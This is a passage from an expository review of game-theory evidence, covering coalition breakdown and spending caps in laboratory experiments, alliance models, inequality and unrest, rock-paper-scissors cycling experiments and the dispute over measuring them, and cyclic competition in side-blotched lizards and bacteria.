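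The participants' choices suggest how the coalitions broke up. Over the first ten matches, a player who had just cooperated stopped in the next round

- 19 per cent of the time if both others had cooperated;
- 43 per cent of the time if one had;
- 69 per cent of the time if neither had.

Even a complete coalition was fragile. If three players each have a 19 per cent chance of defecting and decide independently, there is a 47 per cent chance that at least one will defect. Rebuilding a coalition was much harder, because after a round in which nobody cooperated, players defected again 97 per cent of the time. This pattern looks like a defection cascade, but it may arise partly because trios with less cooperative people lose members sooner.

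Spending matched the theory less well. Because no cooperation is expected at ε = 1, players should spend nothing on power. But individuals spent slightly more than at ε = 0, and pairs spent about the same.

Pairs cooperated less than individuals when ε was 0, but not when it was 1. They also reacted more strongly to what others did. After cooperating while both others defected, pairs cooperated again 26 per cent of the time and individuals 40 per cent. After everyone had cooperated, pairs were slightly more likely than individuals to cooperate again.

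To explain the difference, Rosokha and colleagues simulated learners who each keep a list of 100 possible rules, copy those that would have earned more and occasionally change one at random. This process resembles replicator dynamics within each learner. Each member of a simulated pair proposed a rule, and both voted. Pairs cooperated less than individuals at ε = 0 if some players disliked earning less than others. Removing only this envy reversed the difference, and making all players purely selfish eliminated it. Envy may therefore explain the difference, but the experiment did not measure it.

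The theory also suggests a remedy. Rosokha, Lyu and colleagues (2024), in *The Political Hare and the Stag Hunt*, keep ε at 1 but limit how much each player may spend on power. If the limit is low enough for everyone to reach it, all spend the same amount, and a stronger player can no longer extend its lead. With these payoffs, the limit must be below about 42 points, the amount players would otherwise spend at the cooperative equilibrium.

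In the experiment, a low limit of 10 points raised cooperation from 37 to 73 per cent overall, and from 15 to 60 per cent from the eighth round on. When participants could vote on a limit, most learned to agree on a low one. The sessions without a limit took place a year before the others, so differences between the two groups of students may have affected the comparison. But the gap is large and in the direction the theory predicts.

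### Alliances that need an outsider

People may also stay in an alliance because they have learned to trust its members, without working out what they would gain by leaving. Gavrilets, Duenez-Guzman and Vose (2008) model this with a form of reinforcement in *Dynamics of Alliance Formation and the Egalitarian Revolution*. In their model, affinity rather than power carries over from one conflict to the next. Affinity is a number that describes how one individual feels about another.

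Two individuals start a fight, and others who notice it may help one of them. They are more likely to help someone they have a high affinity for. The number of fighters matters more than their individual strength, so a side with twice as many equally strong fighters wins 80 per cent of the time. Affinities change after the fight. In the standard version, they rise by 1 between winners and by 0.5 between losers on the same side, and fall by 0.5 between opponents. All affinities also fade over time.

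Alliances can appear suddenly when the group grows slightly, its members notice more fights, or affinities last longer. Within an alliance, members have similar success whatever their fighting ability. Gavrilets and colleagues suggest that such a change could explain how human hunter-gatherers became more equal than other great apes. If new members inherit or copy others' friendships, a single alliance can grow to include everyone within several generations.

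But an alliance of everyone has lost the outsiders who helped to hold it together. When a member fights an outsider, the other members who join in are nearly all on the same side, and a victory raises the affinity between them by 1. When two members fight each other, the rest like both and help whichever one they consider first, so the alliance splits into two sides of roughly equal size. In a large group, about a quarter of the pairs who take part then win together, a quarter lose together and half are opponents. The average change in affinity is

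¼ × 1 + ¼ × 0.5 − ½ × 0.5 = 0.125.

This is only an eighth of the gain from a victory over an outsider, and affinities fade in the meantime. If losing together lowers affinity by 0.5 instead of raising it, the average change becomes −0.125, and each internal fight weakens the alliance. An alliance that includes everyone can therefore break up because it has no outsiders left to fight, even though its members share the benefits of winning equally. The coalitions in the other models need an unequal division of the gains to break up.

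### Evidence from unrest and history

*Inequality between identity groups and social unrest* (Houle, Ruck and colleagues, 2022) compares country-level data with a model of this kind, in which several factions cooperate economically and compete for political power. The model predicts that growing economic and political inequality tends to end cooperation, even between factions that at first want to cooperate. According to Rosokha and colleagues, Houle and colleagues link economic inequality with social unrest in 75 countries between 1991 and 2016. They use unrest as a stand-in for the breakdown of cooperation, and a measure of the rule of law was highly indicative of where it occurred. This fits the models, in which a strong rule of law means a low ε.

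A correlation of this sort cannot show which causes which. Inequality may lead to unrest, but unrest can also damage poorer regions most and weaken the courts, and poverty or a recent war could cause all of these. Unrest is also an imperfect measure of failed cooperation. A government that jails protesters may see little unrest even if its factions do not cooperate. Demonstrations can also be frequent in a country whose parties still pass laws together. A link between inequality and unrest also does not test the cascade, which is a claim about timing. Testing it would require knowing whether factions leave in quick succession once the weakest are close to the point where they would do better by leaving.

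Barr, Hochleitner and Sonderegger (2024), in *Does increasing inequality threaten social stability?*, describe the existing evidence as mixed. To isolate the effect of inequality on stability, they ran a laboratory experiment in which two groups interact repeatedly and have a reason to coordinate. Outside the laboratory, researchers can look for changes in inequality unrelated to politics, such as good rains that benefit the largest landowners most.

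The historical cases that Lawson and Oak collect are weaker evidence still. They include revolts in the Persian Empire under Xerxes, the division of Alexander the Great's empire, the wars of the late Roman Republic and the Russian revolutions of 1905 and 1917. Some resemble the model closely. Rome's Italian allies, for example, fought the Social War to end their second-class status after Rome had expanded abroad. Others fit less well. Alexander's empire broke up when its leader died, scholars associate the final collapse of Angkor with climate, and the slaves who rebelled against Rome had never been partners in a coalition they could choose to leave.

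Lawson and Oak call the examples "necessarily selective" and do not present them as proof. They chose states that collapsed or suffered unrest after a display of strength, so the examples cannot show whether strong states collapse more often than weak ones. A test would have to include powerful states that survived, and measure how power was distributed among their factions before anyone knew the outcome.

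Models can rule out explanations as well as illustrate them. *Cliodynamics in indexed scientific literature (2003–2026)*, a review of mathematical research on history, cites a study by Kondor and Turchin as its clearest example. They concluded that exhausted soil could not account for the booms and busts of early farming populations. No comparable test has yet distinguished the defection cascade from other explanations of state collapse.

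## Cycles in the laboratory and in nature

Experimenters can rerun a rock-paper-scissors contest with different payoffs, which is impossible with a historical event such as the fall of an empire. They choose payoffs that should make the mixed equilibrium stable or unstable, then use the theory to predict the direction, size and duration of the population's cycles. In animal studies, researchers have often had to estimate the payoffs from the same populations whose cycles they want to explain, which makes the evidence weaker.

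### Stable and unstable payoffs in the laboratory

Cason, Friedman and Hopkins (2013), in *Cycles and Instability in a Rock-Paper-Scissors Population Game*, held eleven sessions with groups of eight students at Purdue University and the University of California, Santa Cruz. Each player earned the average payoff from playing against the whole group. The payoffs to the strategy in the left-hand column were:

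| | Stable game: against Rock | against Paper | against Scissors | Unstable game: against Rock | against Paper | against Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Rock** | 36 | 24 | 66 | 60 | 0 | 66 |
| **Paper** | 96 | 36 | 30 | 72 | 60 | 30 |
| **Scissors** | 24 | 96 | 36 | 0 | 72 | 60 |

Both games have the same equilibrium, with 25 per cent Rock, 25 per cent Paper and 50 per cent Scissors, and the same equilibrium payoff of 48 points. In the stable game, a win pays 30 to 60 points more than a draw, and a loss pays 6 to 12 points less. In the unstable game, a win pays only 6 to 12 points more than a draw, and a loss pays 30 to 60 points less. Under the replicator equation, the eigenvalues are −6 ± 15.6i in the stable game and 6 ± 15.6i in the unstable one. Each full cycle should therefore shrink a small deviation from equilibrium to about 9 per cent of its size in the stable game and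 multiply it by about 11 in the unstable one. A third game swapped the first two strategies of the unstable game, which reverses the order in which the strategies beat one another.

Players saw only the labels A, B and C. They chose by clicking on a triangle whose colours showed what each mixture would currently earn. In the continuous treatments, they could click at any time during a 180-second period. Their mixture then changed either instantly or slowly, taking ten seconds to move from one corner to another. In the discrete treatments, each period had 20 rounds of nine seconds, and everyone's choices took effect together. Players could choose any mixture in one of these treatments and only pure strategies in the other.

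To count cycles, Cason and colleagues drew a line in the triangle from the equilibrium to the edge, along which Rock is at 25 per cent and Paper is below 25 per cent. They counted how often the group's average mixture crossed this "tripwire" in each direction. Their rotation index is the number of counter-clockwise crossings minus the number of clockwise ones, divided by the total. It is 1 if every crossing is counter-clockwise, −1 if every crossing is clockwise, and near zero if there is no consistent direction.

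| Game and treatment | Counter-clockwise crossings per period | Clockwise crossings per period | Rotation index | Average squared distance from equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable, slow | 9.3 | 0.9 | 0.86 | 0.014 |
| Stable, instant | 24.1 | 5.8 | 0.64 | 0.039 |
| Stable, rounds with mixtures | 2.1 | 1.3 | 0.30 | 0.048 |
| Stable, rounds with pure strategies | 0.5 | 0.7 | −0.04 | 0.093 |
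| Unstable, slow | 8.3 | 0.0 | 1.00 | 0.044 |
| Unstable, instant | 30.3 | 1.9 | 0.89 | 0.112 |
| Unstable, rounds with mixtures | 1.8 | 0.3 | 0.78 | 0.089 |
| Unstable, rounds with pure strategies | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.68 | 0.129 |
| Unstable and reversed, slow | 0.3 | 8.5 | −0.94 | 0.048 |

The index differed significantly from zero in every case except the two stable games played in rounds. Reversing the ring reversed the cycles, as predicted. In the slow treatment, a full cycle took about 20 seconds with either kind of payoff. Cason and colleagues found no significant difference in cycle frequency between the stable and unstable games, which is consistent with the games' eigenvalues having the same imaginary part.

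The size of the swings fits the theory less well. The swings were larger in the unstable game under every treatment, but they did not die away in the stable one. Even in the later periods of the continuous treatments, groups playing the stable game stayed about 0.10 from equilibrium. When players could use only pure strategies, chance accounted for much of the distance. Eight players who each drew a strategy at random with the equilibrium probabilities would produce an average squared distance of 0.078, compared with the 0.093 observed in the stable game.

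In the unstable game, the replicator equation predicts swings that grow until they reach the boundary. If each turn multiplied a deviation by 11, a group would reach the boundary within the first few turns of a period. The groups instead kept circling well inside the triangle, which the logit rule allows. With noise at level η, the real part of the rule's eigenvalues in this game is about 6/η − 1, so moderate noise can slow the growth and produce a smaller limit cycle.

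In the stable game, the real part is about −6/η − 1, which is always negative. Cason and colleagues suggest that swings persisted because players changed too much at once. With η = 5, for example, the mixture becomes unstable if the group moves more than about 30 per cent of the way to its noisy best reply each round. They proposed this explanation after seeing the data, and it fits the rounds better than the slow treatment. There, chance may have kept restarting swings that would otherwise have died away, as it can in any small population.

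### Average play when learning does not converge

Best-response dynamics also predict a cycle of limited size in the unstable game. The population heads straight for the strategy that currently pays best, and turns when another strategy overtakes it. Its path approaches a triangle, called a Shapley triangle after Lloyd Shapley:

| Rock at the corner | Paper at the corner | Scissors at the corner | Population then heads towards | Time to the next corner |
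|---|---|---|---|---|
| 69.4% | 2.8% | 27.8% | Paper | 1.49 |
| 15.6% | 78.1% | 6.3% | Scissors | 2.17 |
| 1.8% | 8.9% | 89.3% | Rock | 1.17 |

The average position on this path is the *time average of the Shapley polygon*, or TASP. Each strategy's share x changes at the rate B − x, where B is 1 when that strategy has the highest payoff and 0 otherwise. Each share returns to its starting value after a full lap, so its average equals the fraction of time that the strategy has the highest payoff. Paper's average share is 1.49/4.83, or 31 per cent, while Rock's is 24 per cent and Scissors' is 45 per cent. Every lap takes the same time, so the average converges, unlike the average of a heteroclinic cycle under the replicator equation.

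| | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | 25% | 25% | 50% | 48.0 |
| TASP, unstable game | 24% | 31% | 45% | 51.1 |
| Observed, stable game | 23–25% | 27–32% | 43–50% | 47.6–48.0 |
| Observed, unstable game | 21–25% | 28–34% | 43–49% | 49.1–50.7 |

Average play was within about nine percentage points of the Nash equilibrium for every strategy. In the unstable games, including the reversed one, it was closer to the TASP in four cases out of five. The exception was the ordinary unstable game in the slow treatment, even though Cason and colleagues think slow adjustment best matches the theory's assumptions. The stable game has no Shapley triangle, yet groups that played it in rounds with pure strategies averaged 25 per cent Rock, 32 per cent Paper and 43 per cent Scissors. Average shares near the TASP are therefore weak evidence that players are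 following a Shapley triangle. The higher payoffs in the unstable game do not establish this either, because swings of any kind around the equilibrium raise the average payoff in that game.

An earlier experiment, reported in *Testing the TASP* (Cason, Friedman and Hopkins, 2009), separated the two predictions more widely by adding a fourth strategy, "Dumb", which is never the best reply to a pure strategy. Dumb earns 90 against Rock, Paper or Scissors and nothing against itself, while the other three earn 20 against it. Among those three, a loss earns nothing in either version of the game. A draw earns 90 and a win 120 in the unstable version, while a draw earns 60 and a win 150 in the stable version. Half the players use Dumb at the Nash equilibrium of both versions. But in the unstable version, learning leads to a cycle among the other three strategies, so the TASP predicts that nobody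 uses Dumb.

The experiment had 144 participants in twelve sessions. They met in random pairs for 80 rounds and earned either $2 or $5 per 100 points. Higher pay should make players more careful. This should bring the share of Dumb closer to 50 per cent in both versions if players settle at an equilibrium with random errors, but should lower that share in the unstable version if they learn by responding to past play.

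| | Low pay | High pay |
|---|---|---|
| **Unstable version, share of Dumb** | 37% | 26% |
| **Stable version, share of Dumb** | 42% | 38% |

Players chose Dumb least often in the unstable version with high pay, as learning theory predicts, but they still chose it 26 per cent of the time. Dumb also became more common over time in every treatment, which the theory does not predict for the unstable version. Cason and colleagues fitted a learning model to the choices and found that players responded too weakly to payoffs for the equilibrium to be unstable in theory. Higher pay did not consistently strengthen their response. The comparison between treatments supports the TASP, but the estimated learning process does not explain why.

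### The dispute over games played in rounds

In real contests, players often choose at the same time and see the result only afterwards. Cason and colleagues concluded that the stable game showed weak or no cycles under these conditions. Wang, Zhu and Xu (2013), in *A Comment on "Cycles and Instability in a Rock-Paper-Scissors Population Game"*, found two errors in how Cason and colleagues had counted crossings of the tripwire, the line used to detect cycles. The program used a step's midpoint, not the point where the step met the line, to determine whether it had crossed. It also left out steps that began or ended exactly on the line, each of which should count as half a crossing. According to Wang and colleagues, Cason and colleagues confirmed the errors at a conference.

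Correcting the errors alone did not change the result. The index for the stable game became 0.38 with mixtures and 0.13 with pure strategies, and neither differed significantly from zero. After Wang and colleagues moved the end of the tripwire away from the Nash equilibrium, the indices were 0.41 and 0.14, and both were significant.

Moving the line is reasonable, since a population may circle its actual average rather than the Nash equilibrium. But Wang and colleagues searched the whole triangle for cycles, which will sometimes produce a significant result by chance. Their reference point for pure strategies has 40 per cent Paper, whereas players chose Paper only 32 per cent of the time. It would be fairer to choose the reference point before looking at the direction of the crossings.

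Longer experiments provide better evidence. In *Do cycles dissipate when subjects must choose simultaneously?*, Xu and Wang (2012) had twelve groups of six students play 300 rounds in random pairs. A win paid 2 points, a draw 1 and a loss 0, and players learned only the result of their own match. On average, a group crossed the tripwire 28.75 times in the predicted direction and 20.25 times in the other, which gives an average index of 0.17. Nine groups had a net rotation in the predicted direction, two had none and one had a slight net rotation the other way.

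Such a weak rotation is easy to miss. Xu and Wang found that it became significant only after 100 to 150 rounds, which may explain why Hoffman, Suetens, Nowak and Gneezy reported no cycles in an experiment with 30 sessions of 100 rounds. In *Cycle frequency in standard Rock-Paper-Scissors games*, Xu, Zhou and Wang (2013) measured 0.029 cycles per round, or about one every 35 rounds, a rate that a logit model could reproduce. Like Xu and Wang, they had twelve groups of six, so the two studies may not be independent.

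*Social cycling and conditional responses in the Rock-Paper-Scissors game* (2014) reports that play in rounds cycled at all five payoff settings tested. The cycles were slightly more frequent in the second half of the game than in the first, so they were not dying out. Simultaneous choice evidently does not prevent cycles. But because cycles appeared at every payoff setting tested, their presence does not show whether the equilibrium is stable.

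Cycles also appeared in the data on Dumb, where the original analysis had reported none. Wang (2013), in *Cyclic motions in Dekel-Scotchmer Game Experiments*, measured the area the path sweeps out around a reference point between successive rounds, counting one direction as positive and the other as negative. For a closed loop, the average does not depend on the reference point, which avoids the problem with the tripwire. Wang found rotation among Rock, Paper and Scissors in all four treatments, strongest in the unstable version with high pay. However, the statistical significance is overstated, because the tests treat more than 200 successive rounds per treatment as independent observations when there were only three sessions.

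### Side-blotched lizards

The best-known natural example is a small lizard from California, *Uta stansburiana*. Orange-throated males are aggressive and hold large territories with several females. Blue-throated males have smaller territories and guard their mates. Yellow-throated males have no territory, but they look like females and can mate unnoticed on an orange male's land. Orange therefore beats blue, blue beats yellow, and yellow beats orange.

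Barry Sinervo and Curtis Lively described this contest in a 1996 article, which *An introduction to evolutionary game theory* (Hilbe, 2025) reproduces in part. They recorded the males' colours on a 250-metre sandstone outcrop from 1990 to 1995, following 62 to 127 males a year from 1991 on. The lizards mature in one year, so the record covers about six generations. Blue was common in 1991, orange in 1992, yellow in 1993 and 1994, and blue again in 1995.

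Sinervo and Lively measured payoffs in the field by mapping how many females lived in each male's home range. In 1992, a blue male had on average 0.11 fewer females to himself for each orange neighbour. A yellow male had 0.23 more females to himself for each orange neighbour, and a share of a further 0.54. These figures measure access to females, not surviving offspring. A model that used them predicted cycles, but the study did not test a prediction made in advance. According to The New York Times (2026), the two biologists recognised the game while puzzling over their data in a coffee shop.

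A longer record suggests a different kind of cycle. Friedman, Magnani and colleagues (2017), in *Evolutionary games, climate and the generation of diversity*, used counts of the original population from 1990 to 2013. They added three populations that researchers had started in 1999 with laboratory-bred young, making a different colour the most common in each. They estimated payoffs indirectly, by looking for the payoff table with which the discrete replicator rule best predicted the next year's shares.

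In the fitted game, each colour does best against the one it should beat, but does worst of the three when it is common. This makes the mixture strongly stable, at about 38 per cent orange, 40 per cent blue and 22 per cent yellow. A population that starts far from this mixture would come within sampling error of it in five to eight years. But hot summers and changes in population density keep moving the equilibrium, and in many years one colour's equilibrium share falls to zero. The colour frequencies follow the moving equilibrium, which produces swings of four to five years.

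The three new populations support this account. They started out of step with the original one, but all four were cycling roughly together within ten years. Shared weather could bring them into step, but separate contests would not. The model also predicted colour frequencies elsewhere in the species' range from local temperatures. But the exact payoffs are uncertain, because the full model has 25 independent parameters, estimated from about 65 year-to-year changes.

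Friedman and colleagues' assumption that each colour had its own gene variant now also needs revision. In *The genetics, evolution, and maintenance of a biological rock-paper-scissors game*, Corl, Guzman and colleagues (2026) found only two variants, one associated with orange and one with blue. Yellow males appear to develop from the same genetic background as blue ones. In the replicator equation, offspring inherit blue and yellow as separate strategies, and a strategy that vanishes never returns. If some males with the blue variant can become yellow, yellow could reappear after vanishing. In simulations by Corl and colleagues, a contest of this kind preserved variety better with two variants and flexible development than with three variants.

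Other lizards with several colour types do not necessarily play the same game. *No evidence for differential sociosexual behavior and space use* reports that the colour types of the European common wall lizard did not differ in sociosexual behaviour or in how they used space.

### Bacteria and unequal growth rates

Bacteria can form a ring as well. In a 2002 experiment by Benjamin Kerr and colleagues, one strain of *E. coli* produced a toxin, a second was sensitive to it and a third was resistant. The toxin producer kills the sensitive strain, the sensitive strain outgrows the resistant one, and the resistant strain outgrows the toxin producer. According to *Multi-strategy evolutionary games*, all three strains survived when they interacted locally, but one took over when they mixed widely. This fits models in which local interaction prolongs coexistence. But coexistence alone is not evidence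 of a cycle, and two of the three wins depend on growth rates.

Such differences are the subject of Tarnita and Traulsen's criticism of the replicator equation. They start from the numbers of each type, not the shares. With two types and a total population of N, type i grows at the rate rᵢ + Nfᵢ, where rᵢ is its growth rate without any interaction and fᵢ its average payoff. Its share x₁ then changes according to

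x₁′ = x₁x₂[(r₁ − r₂) + N(f₁ − f₂)].

If r₁ = r₂, this is the replicator equation at a different speed. If the growth rates differ, the direction of change also depends on N, so an equation for the shares alone is not enough.

One of their examples has the payoff rows (−3, −5) and (1, −4). This is a prisoner's dilemma, because type 2 does better against either opponent, but a population of only type 1 would do better than a population of only type 2. If both types have a growth rate of 1, type 2 takes over and the population settles at N = 1/4. A few individuals of type 1 would then grow at the rate r₁ − 5/4, so they can survive if r₁ is above 1.25. With r₁ = 2, the two types coexist, and type 1 makes up 37.5 per cent of the population.

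A biologist who measured only the shares of the two types would probably infer the wrong game. At this equilibrium N is 8/17, and dividing the growth rates by N and adding them to the payoff rows gives (1.25, −0.75) and (3.125, −1.875). In this inferred game, each type does better than the other when it is rare, as in Hawk-Dove. The game predicts the right shares at this population size but may fail at another, because its payoffs include growth unrelated to the contest.

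Tarnita and Traulsen see this problem in research on yeast. Some yeast cells make an enzyme that breaks down sucrose, and 99 per cent of the resulting glucose escapes to other cells. Biologists who treated this as a prisoner's dilemma expected the cells that make no enzyme to take over. In experiments the two types coexisted, partly because the producers keep the remaining 1 per cent of the glucose and so grow faster when they are rare.

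Unequal growth rates could also help explain how a ring arises. If only Rock and Paper are present, Paper normally eliminates Rock before Scissors can arrive. Suppose Paper alone settles at a population of 1, where it reduces the growth rate of rare Rocks by 2.3. Rock dies out if its own growth rate is 1, but if that rate is 2.5, it still grows at a rate of 0.2. Rock and Paper then coexist, and Scissors can join them later.

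The criticism hardly affects the laboratory experiments, where players do not reproduce. In the lizard study, the fitted payoffs cover everything that affects how many males reach adulthood, and they can vary with population density. This reduces the problem, but it also means that the payoffs reflect more than contests between males.

### Distinguishing a cycle from noise

Independent random choices have no preferred direction, so a long record of them should contain about as many turns one way as the other. A single turn is weak evidence, because once each of three colours has been the most common and the first has returned, the order has an even chance of matching the predicted ring by chance. The probability that six independent groups would all turn in the predicted direction by chance is only 1 in 64.

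A consistent direction of cycling shows that choices depend on one another, but not that the cycle sustains itself. Swings that die away and restart after each disturbance turn in the same direction as self-sustaining cycles and can have the same period. Neither direction nor period could therefore distinguish the two kinds of cycle in the stable and unstable games of Cason and colleagues.

Larger groups could help distinguish a limit cycle from swings caused by chance. With 32 players instead of eight, chance swings should be about half as large, while a limit cycle should stay roughly the same size. In a field study, a long, separately measured record of disturbances can serve a similar purpose. Friedman and colleagues used temperature in this way.

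Changing the payoffs is an even stronger test, because random swings would not reverse when the ring is reversed. Nobody can reverse the lizards' contest, but every hot summer changes its payoffs. The model fitted to the counts up to 2013 predicts which colours should gain after each later summer, so new counts could test it without refitting.
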